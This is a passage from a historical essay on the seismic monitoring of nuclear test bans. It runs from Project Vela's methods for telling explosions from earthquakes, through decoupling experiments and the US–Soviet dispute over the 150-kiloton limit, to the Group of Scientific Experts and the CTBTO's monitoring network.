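Analysts can identify many events as earthquakes from their location and depth, without looking at the shape of the waves. Nobody can dig a test shaft 30 km deep, and an explosion under the ocean floor would require a conspicuous operation at sea. Richards and Zavales cite a later study by Lynn Sykes and others, in which 90 percent of events with a body-wave magnitude of 4.5 or more were deeper than 30 km, more than 25 km out to sea, or both. That was enough to classify them as earthquakes, but analysts still needed a discriminant for the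 other 10 percent.

Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who had specialised in quarry blasts, proposed a way to tell nuclear explosions from earthquakes. Earthquakes send out a P-wave and a slower, usually much stronger S-wave, which moves rock from side to side. Leet noticed that records of nuclear explosions often had a strong P-wave and no S-wave, a pattern he called the "lonesome P". But many explosions produced S-waves, and seismologists made the method reliable only in the 1990s, using recordings from closer to the source.

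The method that worked for telling explosions from earthquakes compared waves that travel through the Earth's interior (body waves) with waves that travel along its surface. At a distant station, body waves such as the P-wave typically vibrate between about 0.5 and 5 times a second, while surface waves take around 20 seconds per cycle. An explosion briefly pushes on a small volume of rock, whereas an earthquake is a slip along a fault that usually covers a larger area and lasts longer, so it puts more of its energy into slow waves. An explosion and an earthquake can therefore produce equally strong body waves but very different surface waves.

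James Brune and others tested this on more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions in California and Nevada. When they compared events with equally large short-period waves, most of the earthquakes had surface waves five to ten times as large as the largest from an explosion. Their paper came out on 1 June 1963, six weeks before the Moscow negotiations that dropped underground tests from the treaty.

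Seismologists turned the comparison into a routine measurement by using two magnitudes for each event, mb from its body waves and Ms from its surface waves. One early demonstration used Long Shot, the Vela Uniform explosion on Amchitka in the Aleutian Islands. Liebermann and Pomeroy found that it had an Ms of only 3.9, while an earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, this gap of 2.2 means Long Shot's surface waves were roughly 160 times smaller than the earthquake's would have been. Liebermann and Pomeroy then applied the method to two events in southern Algeria and correctly identified both as nuclear explosions.

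Long Shot was an unusually clear case. A study completed in 1971 found an average separation of 0.8 units between Nevada explosions and earthquakes. At the same mb, an earthquake's surface waves were therefore on average a little over six times (10^0.8) as large as an explosion's.

Whether a gap of 0.8 units is enough depends on how widely individual events scatter around the averages. If both groups followed a normal distribution with an illustrative standard deviation of 0.2 units, and analysts drew the boundary halfway between the averages, they would misclassify about 2 percent of each group. If better measurement cut the standard deviation to 0.1 units, they would misclassify only about one event in 30,000. Seismologists therefore spent years improving their measurements of the two magnitudes, which reduced both false alarms and missed tests.

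The method was weakest for small events, because an explosion's surface waves can disappear into the noise. Missing surface waves are still evidence of an explosion, but only if analysts know that an earthquake of the same mb would have produced detectable ones. In the 1971 results, the method seemed reliable to below mb 4, and earthquakes and explosions did not appear to merge as events got smaller. With the standard network, analysts could use the method routinely worldwide down to mb 4.5, which by later formulas is about 5 kt in Nevada and little more than 1 kt at the main Soviet test site.

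### Muffling an explosion

All this assumed that the tester was not trying to hide the explosion. In early 1959 Albert Latter of RAND worked out the theory of decoupling, or muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which American scientists presented to their Soviet counterparts later that year. An ordinary underground explosion melts and crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, most of the energy would go into raising the pressure of the gas inside. The wall would stretch and spring back without permanent damage, and the seismic waves would be far weaker.

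Latter's criterion requires a cavity large enough to keep the pressure on its wall to no more than half the pressure from the weight of the rock above, or p ≤ ½ρgh, where ρ is the density of the rock, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the depth. At 1,000 m, in rock of 2.2 tonnes per cubic metre, the limit is a little over 100 times atmospheric pressure. A bigger explosion therefore needs a bigger cavity. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a 5 kt explosion in salt at about 900 m would need a spherical cavity about 73 m across. The tester would have to dig or dissolve about 200,000 cubic metres of salt without attracting attention.

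Estimates of how much decoupling weakens the signal varied widely:

| Year | Basis | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Latter's theory | Up to 300 |
| 1959 | Berkner Panel's judgement, for apparent yield | About 10 |
| 1959–60 | COWBOY, chemical explosions in salt | About 100, or 10 to 30 if the charge was too big for the cavity |
| 1963 | Romney's testimony to Congress | 200 |
| 1966 | Calculation made just before Sterling | About 125 |
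| 1966 | Sterling, a 0.38 kt nuclear explosion in salt | About 72 |
| 1976 | Soviet explosion of 8 to 10 kt in salt at Azgir | 12 to 15 |

The first experiments, called COWBOY, took place in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana, between December 1959 and March 1960. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Cavities*, a report on the series, describes charges of 20 pounds to a ton fired in spherical cavities 6 or 15 feet in radius. For each charge, the team fired an equal one packed tightly into the salt and compared the waves. Latter's theory predicted that the cavities would reduce the waves by a factor of 132 under these conditions.

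The results broadly supported the theory. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*, an analysis from the Livermore weapons laboratory, reports a factor of 100 and describes this as consistent with Latter's 300. The 300 came from comparing a calculated explosion in a salt cavity with the measured waves from RAINIER, which was in tuff, so it combined the effect of the cavity with the effect of changing the rock. COWBOY tested only the cavity. The remaining factor of about three depended on a belief that an ordinary buried explosion would produce weaker waves in salt than in tuff.

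GNOME contradicted that belief in December 1961. American scientists had expected a packed explosion in salt to give a signal perhaps two and a half times smaller than one in tuff. Instead, GNOME's waves were larger than those of a more powerful explosion in tuff, and stations as far away as Japan and Sweden recorded them. Some of the difference came from the rock the waves passed through, so GNOME can't be used to correct Latter's figure exactly, but it removed much of the case for a factor above about 100. Romney nevertheless gave Congress a factor of 200 in March 1963, when senators were deciding whether they could support a comprehensive ban.

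A nuclear test of decoupling took much longer. Project DRIBBLE, the part of Vela Uniform that dealt with decoupling, was planned as six explosions, some in cavities and some packed into salt. It ran out of money after the exploratory drilling and resumed in September 1962 with a plan for a 100-ton shot. The cavity for that shot would take a year to build and cost $3.2 million. Richards and Zavales report that by 1965 the project had spent more than that without starting on the cavity. They take the delay as a sign of how hard decoupling would be for a state that also had to keep it secret.

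Their date can apply only to a purpose-built cavity, because by then the project had already made a cavity with a bomb. On 22 October 1964 the Salmon test set off a 5.3 kt explosion 826 m underground in a Mississippi salt dome, leaving a cavity about 17 m in radius. On 3 December 1966 the project detonated a 0.38 kt device, Sterling, suspended in the middle of that cavity.

Sterling's waves were about 72 times weaker than those of a packed explosion of the same size. Denny and Goodman (1990) reanalyzed the records in *A case study of the seismic source function* and confirmed this factor. They concluded that full decoupling in a cavity of this kind would give only a slightly higher one, contrary to the initial impression that the cavity had been too small and that a bigger one might have hidden more. The best measured figure is therefore about a quarter of the one that alarmed negotiators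 in 1959, but several times the Berkner Panel's.

The tests at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan, better show what happens at yields that matter to weapons designers. In 1971 the Soviet Union exploded 64 kt in a salt dome there, leaving a cavity about 74 m across. In 1976 it fired 8 to 10 kt in the same cavity. Computer models adjusted to match Sterling gave a 50- to 65-fold reduction in the seismic signal for this shot, but measurements at distant stations gave only a 12- to 15-fold reduction. The explosion was too powerful for the cavity and strained the salt beyond the point where it could spring back. Stations as far away as Canada recorded it at magnitude 4.06, and news reports at the time said analysts had promptly identified it as a decoupled nuclear test.

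Making the cavity with a bomb would require an explosion about 14 to 20 times as large as the one it is meant to hide, and nothing would muffle that first explosion. To hide a 1 kt test this way, a state would first have to set off at least 14 kt, which the world's seismographs could detect. Digging or dissolving a cavity avoids this problem but leaves large amounts of salt or brine to dispose of.

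The National Research Council concluded in its 2012 report that decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kt, with the seismic signal reduced by a factor of 50 to 100, are not credible for the countries that concern the United States. It acknowledged that experts had disagreed strongly about this for fifty years. The evidence is thin on both sides, since Sterling is still the only nuclear explosion known to have been almost fully decoupled. The Council found the lack of such tests surprising, because critics of a ban had cited decoupling throughout that time as one of the main obstacles to verifying it. While the United States was still testing, it gave such experiments little priority or money except at very small yields.

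### Capability came first, and the treaty did not follow

Richards and Zavales judge that seismic methods had caught up with Washington's 1963 requirement by the late 1960s. By then, analysts could have used location, depth and the comparison of Ms with mb to monitor a ban on explosions above magnitude 4.75, though they would have needed more stations in and around the Soviet Union. Richards and Zavales estimate that the Geneva network of 170 posts, if governments had built it, would have worked down to about mb 3, where signals are a tenth the size of those at mb 4, the stated goal at the time.

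Seismologists' progress in identifying nuclear tests applied mainly to explosions that nobody tried to muffle. The National Research Council calculated that a fully muffled, or decoupled, 10 kt explosion at Azgir would have a magnitude of only 3.4, far below what the standard network could identify. But American officials had known about decoupling since 1959 and were still prepared in early 1963 to accept a comprehensive ban with seven inspections a year, so seismology met the standard they were setting at the time within about five years.

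*Seismic verification of underground explosions* calls a verifiable comprehensive ban "a contradiction in terms", because no technology can rule out very small explosions. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, accepts this limit but argues that a comprehensive ban can still serve the national interest if its benefits outweigh the harm from violations too small to detect.

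Apart from a brief attempt in the late 1970s, serious work on a comprehensive treaty did not resume until January 1994. A lack of seismology does not easily explain this gap of about 25 years. According to the National Academies chapter, the political forces behind treaty negotiations are generally not tied to monitoring capability. The budgets are consistent with this, since ARPA's annual spending on seismic research and new arrays fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, its lowest level in the years to 1987, even though governments had just taken up a comprehensive ban again. Part of the fall may reflect the end of the big construction projects.

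Treaties also led to research. The Joint Chiefs made better means of detecting violations one of their conditions for supporting the 1963 treaty. Richards and Zavales find that the great improvements came after the treaty, from the practical work of monitoring other countries' underground weapon tests.

Vela is poor evidence that research produces treaties, but better evidence for starting research early. Within three years of its launch, the programme had led the United States to ask for fewer inspections, but the discriminant that would have ruled out most of the suspicious earthquakes as possible explosions appeared only weeks before the negotiators in Moscow settled for a partial ban. Seismologists had known for years, from quarry blasts, that explosions and earthquakes excite different kinds of waves in different proportions. Had they received Vela's money in 1954 instead of 1959, they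 might well have had a usable method by the time Kennedy and Khrushchev were arguing over whether to allow three inspections or seven, though that would not have removed all the opposition in Washington.

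## The dispute over Soviet compliance with the 150-kiloton limit, 1974 to 1990

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. They had hoped to sign an agreement limiting strategic weapons at the same summit but could not get one ready, and a cap on underground tests gave them something to announce. The treaty banned tests above 150 kilotons (kt) from 31 March 1976. Under Project Vela, seismologists had worked on detecting and identifying explosions. Stations all over the world can do both for a 150 kt explosion, so seismologists now had to work on measuring the size of each explosion.

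Seismology had little to do with the choice of 150 kt. Stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kt. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kt and that Nixon proposed 100 kt in Moscow. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, then raised the figure because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150 kt. Both sides also had nearly two years to test larger warheads before the cap took effect.

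Both governments said they were keeping to the limit, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. President Carter withdrew it from the Senate because he wanted a full ban and feared that opponents would use the vote to attach conditions that blocked one. Under the treaty's protocol, each side was to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area, but only after ratification. Ratification would therefore have given American seismologists data to help them interpret signals from the Soviet site, but senators later held back partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately.

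### How a legal test could look three times too big

A government can work out the yield of its own test from the radioactive products. Everyone else has to infer it from seismic waves. Analysts first calculate a magnitude from the P-wave at each station:

mb = log(A/T) + C

Here A is the largest ground swing in the first few seconds, in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and C corrects for distance. They then average the values from the stations and convert the result to a yield, using a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. The Americans fitted theirs mostly to their own tests in Nevada and some French tests in the Sahara.

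Nevada was a poor guide to the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan. The rock deep beneath the Nevada site is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P-wave's energy. Semipalatinsk lies on old, cold rock that absorbs much less of it.

Seismologists later found that magnitude m and yield Y in kilotons are related by m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y at the Nevada site and m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y at the Kazakhstan site. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kt in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or 6.08. An analyst who puts 6.08 into the Nevada formula gets log Y = (6.08 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.67, or about 470 kt, so a legal test appears to be more than three times the limit.

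The remedy is to subtract a fixed amount, called a bias correction, from the Soviet magnitude before converting it. With the same two formulas, corrections of different sizes have these effects:

| Correction | Apparent yield of a 150 kt Soviet test | Largest Soviet test that would look legal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 470 kt | 44 kt |
| 0.2 | 265 kt | 81 kt |
| 0.35 | 170 kt | 130 kt |
| 0.4 | 150 kt | 150 kt |

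These figures are only an illustration, because the US government kept the constants in its formula secret and applied a correction from 1977. As soon as the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that runs the American monitoring network began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government firmly denied the violations. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel unanimously agreed that a correction was needed, but recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested. The panel chose the smaller correction to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, which made false alarms much more likely.

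*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives the official correction as 0.2 and says that the evidence already supported at least 0.4 for Semipalatinsk. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the government later raised its figure several times. The National Academies cite slightly different formulas from the ones above, 3.87 + 0.86 log Y for Nevada and 4.45 + 0.77 log Y for Semipalatinsk. These also give a difference between the two sites of just under 0.4 at 150 kt.

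Seismologists could tell without access to the Soviet site that the correction was too small. Surface waves mostly bypass the hot rock under Nevada, so they give a second estimate of yield that needs little or no correction. Evernden and Marsh compared the two estimates for 33 Soviet tests and found that the Nevada P-wave formula gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did. P-waves also travel more slowly through rock that weakens them, so seismologists could estimate the bias from arrival times. They estimated it at 0.45, using data that included arrival times published in Soviet bulletins for a station at Semipalatinsk. The Nevada formula had also overestimated the yield of Long Shot, a 1965 US test in the Aleutians, giving 300 kt when the actual yield was 80 kt.

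### The accusations and the evidence against them

From 1981 to 1990 the US executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. One reason it gave was that the largest Soviet tests had higher P-wave magnitudes than American 150-kt tests, but the difference in rock would be expected to produce higher magnitudes even at the same yield.

A second argument was harder to dismiss because it did not depend on the correction. The largest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, rose from about 5.8 just after the cap took effect to about 6.2 a few years later. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, correctly points out that analysts can compare tests at the same site very accurately even if they are unsure of the absolute yields. A rise of 0.4 means that yields roughly tripled. They could have gone from 150 kt in 1976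 to close to 500 kt, or from about 45 to 50 kt up to 150 kt, which would have been legal. Comparing tests at one site cannot show which happened. The Office of Technology Assessment reports several innocent explanations for the rise, including that the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya.

The Heritage Foundation also presents the 1977 correction as Carter's way of avoiding a confrontation with Moscow. But Defense Department researchers had demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s, before there was a 150-kiloton limit to violate. People were understandably suspicious of the timing, because soon after the limit began, the correction lowered the yield estimates for tests that had looked like 300 kt.

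Statistical studies found a pattern of Soviet testing consistent with the limit. Depending on the method, about 10 of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have had best estimates above 150 kt, and the same method put about as many American tests over the limit. This is normal when a country tests close to the limit, since about half of the estimates for 150 kt explosions will be too high. For the six largest tests in eastern Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986, P-wave estimates with a correction of 0.35 ranged from 140 to 176 kt and averaged 153 kt. Including surface-wave data where available lowered the average to 150 kt.

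Evernden and Marsh used a different set of magnitudes and formulas. Even with a correction of 0.45, they estimated that the largest tests since 1978 averaged about 175 kt, above the limit. They suspected that some detail of the rock or the formula explained the excess, and argued that a weapons designer would gain nothing from testing at 175 kt instead of 150. The two governments had also agreed to tolerate one or two slight accidental breaches a year. So a few Soviet tests may have been somewhat over the limit, but that would fall far short of a programme of tests at 300 kt.

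Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Otto Nuttli (1988) used Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust, to estimate the yields of 30 tests at Novaya Zemlya, and put the largest since April 1976 at 145 kt. Evernden and Marsh also used intelligence estimates, apparently made without seismic data, that put the yields of new Soviet missile warheads at 300 to 600 kt. With a correction of 0.2, the Soviet Union seemed to have carried out no tests in that range before the cap, but five at 600 to 800 kt, for which it had no known warhead. With a correction of 0.35 to 0.4, those five tests fell between 300 and 500 kt.

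Livermore's internal studies found no evidence that the Soviet Union had cheated, and the laboratory's director confirmed this to Congress in 1985. Their conclusion deserves particular weight because Livermore designed nuclear weapons and had a strong interest in continued testing.

### What "a factor of two" meant

Officials told Congress that seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of estimates for a 150 kt test would fall between 75 and 300 kt. In 1987 Robert Barker, a Pentagon official who led the American side in the testing negotiations, told senators that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kt might be as large as 300 kt. He added that such tests could now be militarily significant, since most Soviet intercontinental missile warheads had yields of around 500 kt.

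Van der Vink and Paine argue that Barker mistook uncertainty in yield estimates for an opportunity to cheat. A 300 kt test has only about one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 kt or less, and an equal chance of being estimated at 600 kt or more. A government planning to cheat cannot control whether the estimate will be too high or too low.

Their argument is right about a long series of tests but overstates how well a single test can be judged. The estimated yield of a 150 kt test will exceed 150 kt half the time, so no government could treat every such estimate as a violation. To accuse a compliant country only once in 40 tests at the limit, a government would have to wait for an estimate of 300 kt, and it would then miss half of all actual 300 kt tests.

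Repeated cheating is much harder to hide than a single violation. Averaging ten estimates reduces the factor-of-two uncertainty to a factor of about 1.25 (2 raised to the power 1/√10). Ten tests at 200 kt would give an average between 160 and 250 kt in 95 percent of cases, which is above the limit. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the factor-of-two uncertainty because they expected to detect sustained cheating and thought that a single test above the limit would bring little advantage.

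Averaging removes only random error, though, and a wrong bias correction shifts every estimate in the same direction. Too small a correction produced the false accusations of the 1980s, but overcorrecting would have hidden real violations. With the formulas above, an overcorrection of 0.1 magnitude units would make a Soviet test of about 200 kt look like 150 kt. Sceptics therefore had good reason to ask how anyone knew the right correction.

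Seismologists could also reduce the random error by combining methods. If P-waves, surface waves and Lg waves each have an uncertainty factor of two and their errors are independent, using all three reduces the factor to 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment thought American seismologists could already measure large Soviet tests to within a factor of 1.5 or 1.6, and that calibrating the test site, by recording seismic waves from a few explosions there whose yields were known independently, would reduce this to 1.3. Officials kept quoting a factor of two because the government had not formally adopted the combined method.

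### The case for measuring at the test site

President Reagan wanted to renegotiate the treaty around an on-site technique called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface record how quickly the cable shortens over a few thousandths of a second. Analysts then calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. The administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kt in familiar kinds of rock.

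Those who wanted to use CORRTEX had a serious argument. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, holds that distant seismic stations could not measure yields accurately enough for effective verification. Barker complained that seismologists had no hard data on Soviet yields, only extrapolations from tests in other places, which was largely true in 1987. The exchange of yields promised in 1974 would not have solved this problem, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check the other's figures. A government that had tested at 250 kt could report 150 kt, and the other side would then use that false figure in its formula for estimating yields. With CORRTEX, American scientists could measure a Soviet explosion themselves.

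This strongly supports measuring one or two explosions on site, but gives weaker support to the administration's proposal to measure every test above 50 kt. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would be no more accurate than seismology at a calibrated site, and that one or two on-site measurements could provide the calibration. CORRTEX estimates were also sensitive to small errors in the distance between the bomb and the cable. For a test near 150 kt, a one-metre error in that distance, at a depth of about 700 metres, changes the estimate by about 50 kt. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence spent more than two years studying the monitoring and counterintelligence issues that the treaties raised.

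CORRTEX also could not detect secret tests, since it works only if the tester announces the explosion and lets foreigners drill beside it. It could verify a cap on declared tests but not a comprehensive ban. Van der Vink and Paine think this was part of its appeal. They quote Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official who opposed a test ban. He wrote after leaving office in 1988 that some in the government regarded the technique's limitations "as virtues", because time spent on it would help hold off a full ban. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* much the same.

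Van der Vink and Paine charge more broadly that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainty in seismic measurements, presented it as a fatal flaw and obstructed the collection of data that would have reduced it. They blame a conflict of interest, since the agencies that judged whether a treaty was verifiable also opposed further limits on testing.

Several episodes support the claim of obstruction. In 1979 the United States proposed putting an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk. The Soviet Union accepted, but Washington then said it could not supply the equipment because of export controls imposed after the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 stations in the Soviet Union under the US Geological Survey, and the White House refused. The following year the administration told a House committee that such stations would serve "no practical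 purpose", and complained that there was too little data to support the seismologists' claims.

Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned on nuclear testing and had put its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so its findings are not independent support for his article. Quotations from the other side still make their account of the motives fairly convincing. The effect of the technical doubts on policy is less clear. The Reagan administration openly said that further limits on testing were against the national interest, and better seismology would not have changed that position. The doubts probably mattered more in the Senate, where some members who might have accepted the treaty wanted to know that it could be verified.

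### Stations near Semipalatinsk and a joint experiment

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three temporary seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk site. Scientists from the University of California, San Diego, worked on the project. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987, so at first the stations had no nuclear explosions to record. Soviet engineers set off chemical explosions of known size near the test site. A station 255 km away clearly recorded an explosion of only 10 tons, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at about the same time.

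The stations began to show how well the local rock carried seismic waves, but three were too few to establish how well a network would work across the whole country. Their political effect was larger, because a private group had shown that the Soviet government would allow American instruments close to its main test site. In 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey agreed on a wider programme with the Soviet Academy. By 1993 the programme had 11 stations running in the former Soviet Union and was installing seven more. A comparable number in the United States sent data to Russia.

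In 1988 the two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which they tried out on-site yield measurement at each other's test sites and compared it with seismology. Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada for the American explosion, where CORRTEX cables ran down both the bomb hole and a second hole. According to press reports, the cables gave yields of about 155 and 163 kt, both above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kt, which was below the limit. Neither government seriously thought that the United States had cheated, because with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a 150 kt test can easily be measured as 163 kt. American officials applied this reasoning to their own test, although their government had spent years treating similar readings of Soviet tests as likely violations.

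The Soviet explosion followed on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated a yield of 113 kt from its body waves and surface waves, using formulas that seismologists had worked out beforehand. The National Academies describe the experiment as the ultimate validation of the seismologists' research and say that the earlier accusations rested on flawed science.

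### What data from inside the Soviet Union changed

The new data mostly confirmed the bias of about 0.4 that seismologists had estimated from outside the Soviet Union in the 1970s. While those estimates rested only on inference, officials who disliked the conclusion could call them unproven. It was much harder for them to dispute a measured explosion at the site. Monitors of an AI halt would face a similar problem if they had to estimate a data centre's computation from its power use, because the conversion would depend on hardware and software that they might never have tested. A few training runs of known size on the other side's machines could serve the same purpose as the 1988 explosions.

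People outside the two governments also needed the data. As part of the ratification process, the Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of five past tests. The US government refused to publish these or the yield of the Soviet explosion in the joint experiment, although the Soviet Union had reportedly agreed to their release. In 1989, a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier tests, which gave independent seismologists some of the data they needed. An array in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of these tests, and all four readings fell within the factor-of-1.3 uncertainty claimed for CORRTEX, though four is a small sample.

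DARPA later obtained Soviet yield figures for more than 40 tests at the Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya, according to *Multivariate Seismic Calibration for the Novaya Zemlya Test Site* (1992). *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) reanalyzes well-recorded Semipalatinsk tests and reports a very good fit between their magnitudes and the yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s.

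In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped repeating the charge of "likely" violations and told Congress only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit. On 25 September the Senate unanimously approved the treaty, with new verification arrangements. The administration said it would need an unspecified period of experience with them before considering any further limits on testing. The Senate's resolution supported both continued weapons tests and negotiations towards a complete ban.

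## The Group of Scientific Experts and the 1996 treaty

While the US government was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the 150 kt limit, American and Soviet seismologists were meeting regularly in Geneva to design a network for monitoring a complete ban. They belonged to the Group of Scientific Experts, which worked from 1976 to 1996, although for most of those years nobody was negotiating a comprehensive treaty.

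Seismologists had been attending occasional meetings at the Geneva disarmament conference since 1958. After a meeting in July 1973, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian member of the Group of Scientific Experts, credits them with the idea of a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. The conference set up the group on 22 July 1976.

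The group's mandate was limited to specifying a global network of stations, the communications between them, the data centres that would locate and identify seismic events, and the likely costs. Governments did not ask it whether a ban was desirable or how many inspections a ban would need. This narrow mandate probably helped the group survive, because a government that opposed a ban could send a seismologist to Geneva without conceding anything. The experts of 1958 lacked this protection because Moscow treated their meeting as the first step towards a treaty.

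Experts from 21 member states of the conference attended at least one of the first four sessions, and six other countries sent experts by invitation. Both superpowers took part, although Console does not list the Soviet Union at the first session. China had joined by 1986. National institutes supplied most of the people and equipment, so the group could continue when diplomats had nothing to negotiate.

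### Three trials of a world network

The group divided seismic data into two levels. Level I was a short list of measurements for each signal, such as its arrival time, frequency and amplitude. Every station would send these routinely, typically for ten or more signals a day. Level II was mainly the recorded waveform, which a station would send only on request, for a particular event. The group then tested its designs in three large trials, mostly on natural earthquakes.

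| Trial | Dates | What the stations sent | Who processed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | 1984 | Level I data, mainly over the world weather service's telex links | Experimental international centres |
| GSETT-2 | 1991 | Level I and Level II data over high-speed links | Four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, near Washington |
| GSETT-3 | January 1995 to February 2000 | Data in real time | One prototype centre in Arlington |

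Console is proud of the group and mentions few failures, but the changes between trials suggest where the earlier designs fell short. Somebody at each station had to read the Level I measurements off the seismogram, and nobody elsewhere could check them without the waveform. Under a treaty, that person might work for the government under suspicion. The group began with Level I because telex could carry only about 80 bits a second. In August 1986, a few months after agreeing to American stations near Semipalatinsk, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging Level II data as well. The 1991 trial handled 3.1 megabytes a day. Today's network handles 36 gigabytes a day, more than ten thousand times as much.

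Having four data centres was politically convenient because neither superpower had to rely on the other's analysis. But the centres could reach different conclusions about the same earthquake, and someone would then have to reconcile them. For the third trial, the group switched to a single centre and brought in scientists from many countries to help run it.

GSETT-3 was close to a working version of the treaty's monitoring system. More than 50 countries ran stations, provided data or sent staff. The plan called for 58 primary ("alpha") stations and 93 auxiliary ("beta") stations. Over five years the centre's analysts reviewed and listed 99,212 events, more than 50 a day. The centre used only seismic data at first and later added data from other kinds of sensor.

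The treaty kept the single data centre and the division into primary and auxiliary stations, and it provided for 50 primary stations and 120 auxiliary ones. The total of 170 is almost the same as the number of land posts the experts recommended in 1958. The group met for the last time in August 1996. Its prototype data centre ran until the treaty organisation in Vienna was ready to take over, and the software transfer finished early in 2002.

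### Why the organisation does not give verdicts

The treaty's network, the International Monitoring System, has 321 stations. Among the 151 that are not seismic, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Radionuclide stations are important even for underground tests, because seismic waves can show that an event was an explosion but not that it was nuclear. Laboratories bring the total to 337 facilities. The treaty organisation, the CTBTO (2026), said in February that 307 of them were certified and operating.

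The data centre in Vienna sends member states both the raw recordings and its own analysis, but leaves them to judge whether a state has broken the treaty. They can also use evidence from national technical means. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) contrasts the centre's role with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors must report non-compliance, and that of the Chemical Weapons Convention's secretariat, which must report doubts about compliance.

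This arrangement avoids an official verdict, which would often claim more than the data showed. Chalmers and Wingo cite a British view that no remote method can establish beyond doubt that an underground event was man-made and nuclear. How much doubt to accept is also a political question. But states can still interpret the data to suit themselves, and those with few seismologists depend on other people's interpretations. Sharing the recordings limits self-serving interpretations because outsiders can check them, whereas in the 1980s outsiders had little Soviet data with which to challenge American yield estimates.

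A state can ask another state to explain a suspicious event, and the explanation is due within 48 hours. If it asks through the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, it should have a reply within 96 hours. It can also request an on-site inspection, which needs 30 votes on the council. No state has a veto, and there is no annual quota of inspections, the number Kennedy and Khrushchev argued over. Under the final text, the council can consider evidence from national technical means when it reviews a request, though some states wanted to exclude it. Inspections and the formal clarification procedures become available only when the treaty enters into force.

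### How small an explosion the network can detect

The CTBTO's current detection limit is about 500 tonnes of TNT, a figure Floyd repeated in August in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* (2026). Chalmers and Wingo cite 100 tons from the National Research Council's 2012 report, but that is the yield a state would have to stay below to be 90 percent sure of escaping the seismic network.

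A detection limit depends on the probability of detection used to define it. Corden explains that the 2012 report calculated what at least three stations would detect with 90 percent probability and with 10 percent probability. A government checking on a rival cares about the 90 percent limit, while one planning to cheat cares about the 10 percent limit. At yields between the two, the monitors might miss a test, but the tester could not count on it. According to the same report, a state using a cavity to muffle the explosion would still have to stay below 1 kt to keep the risk of detection to 10 percent.

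The detection limit can be much lower near known test sites. If seismologists have a recording of an earlier explosion at the same place, they can search for weaker signals of the same shape. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) quotes a 2020 report by two Livermore experts suggesting that this method could reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less.

The network has done well in practice. It detected and located all six North Korean tests, and the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025) reports that the area of uncertainty shrank from 800 square kilometres to about 100. The treaty allows an inspection area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. In October 2024 the network recorded two small events in northern Iran, and analysts identified them as natural. Such findings get less attention but are just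 as useful, because they can prevent a false accusation.

### Why the treaty came in 1996

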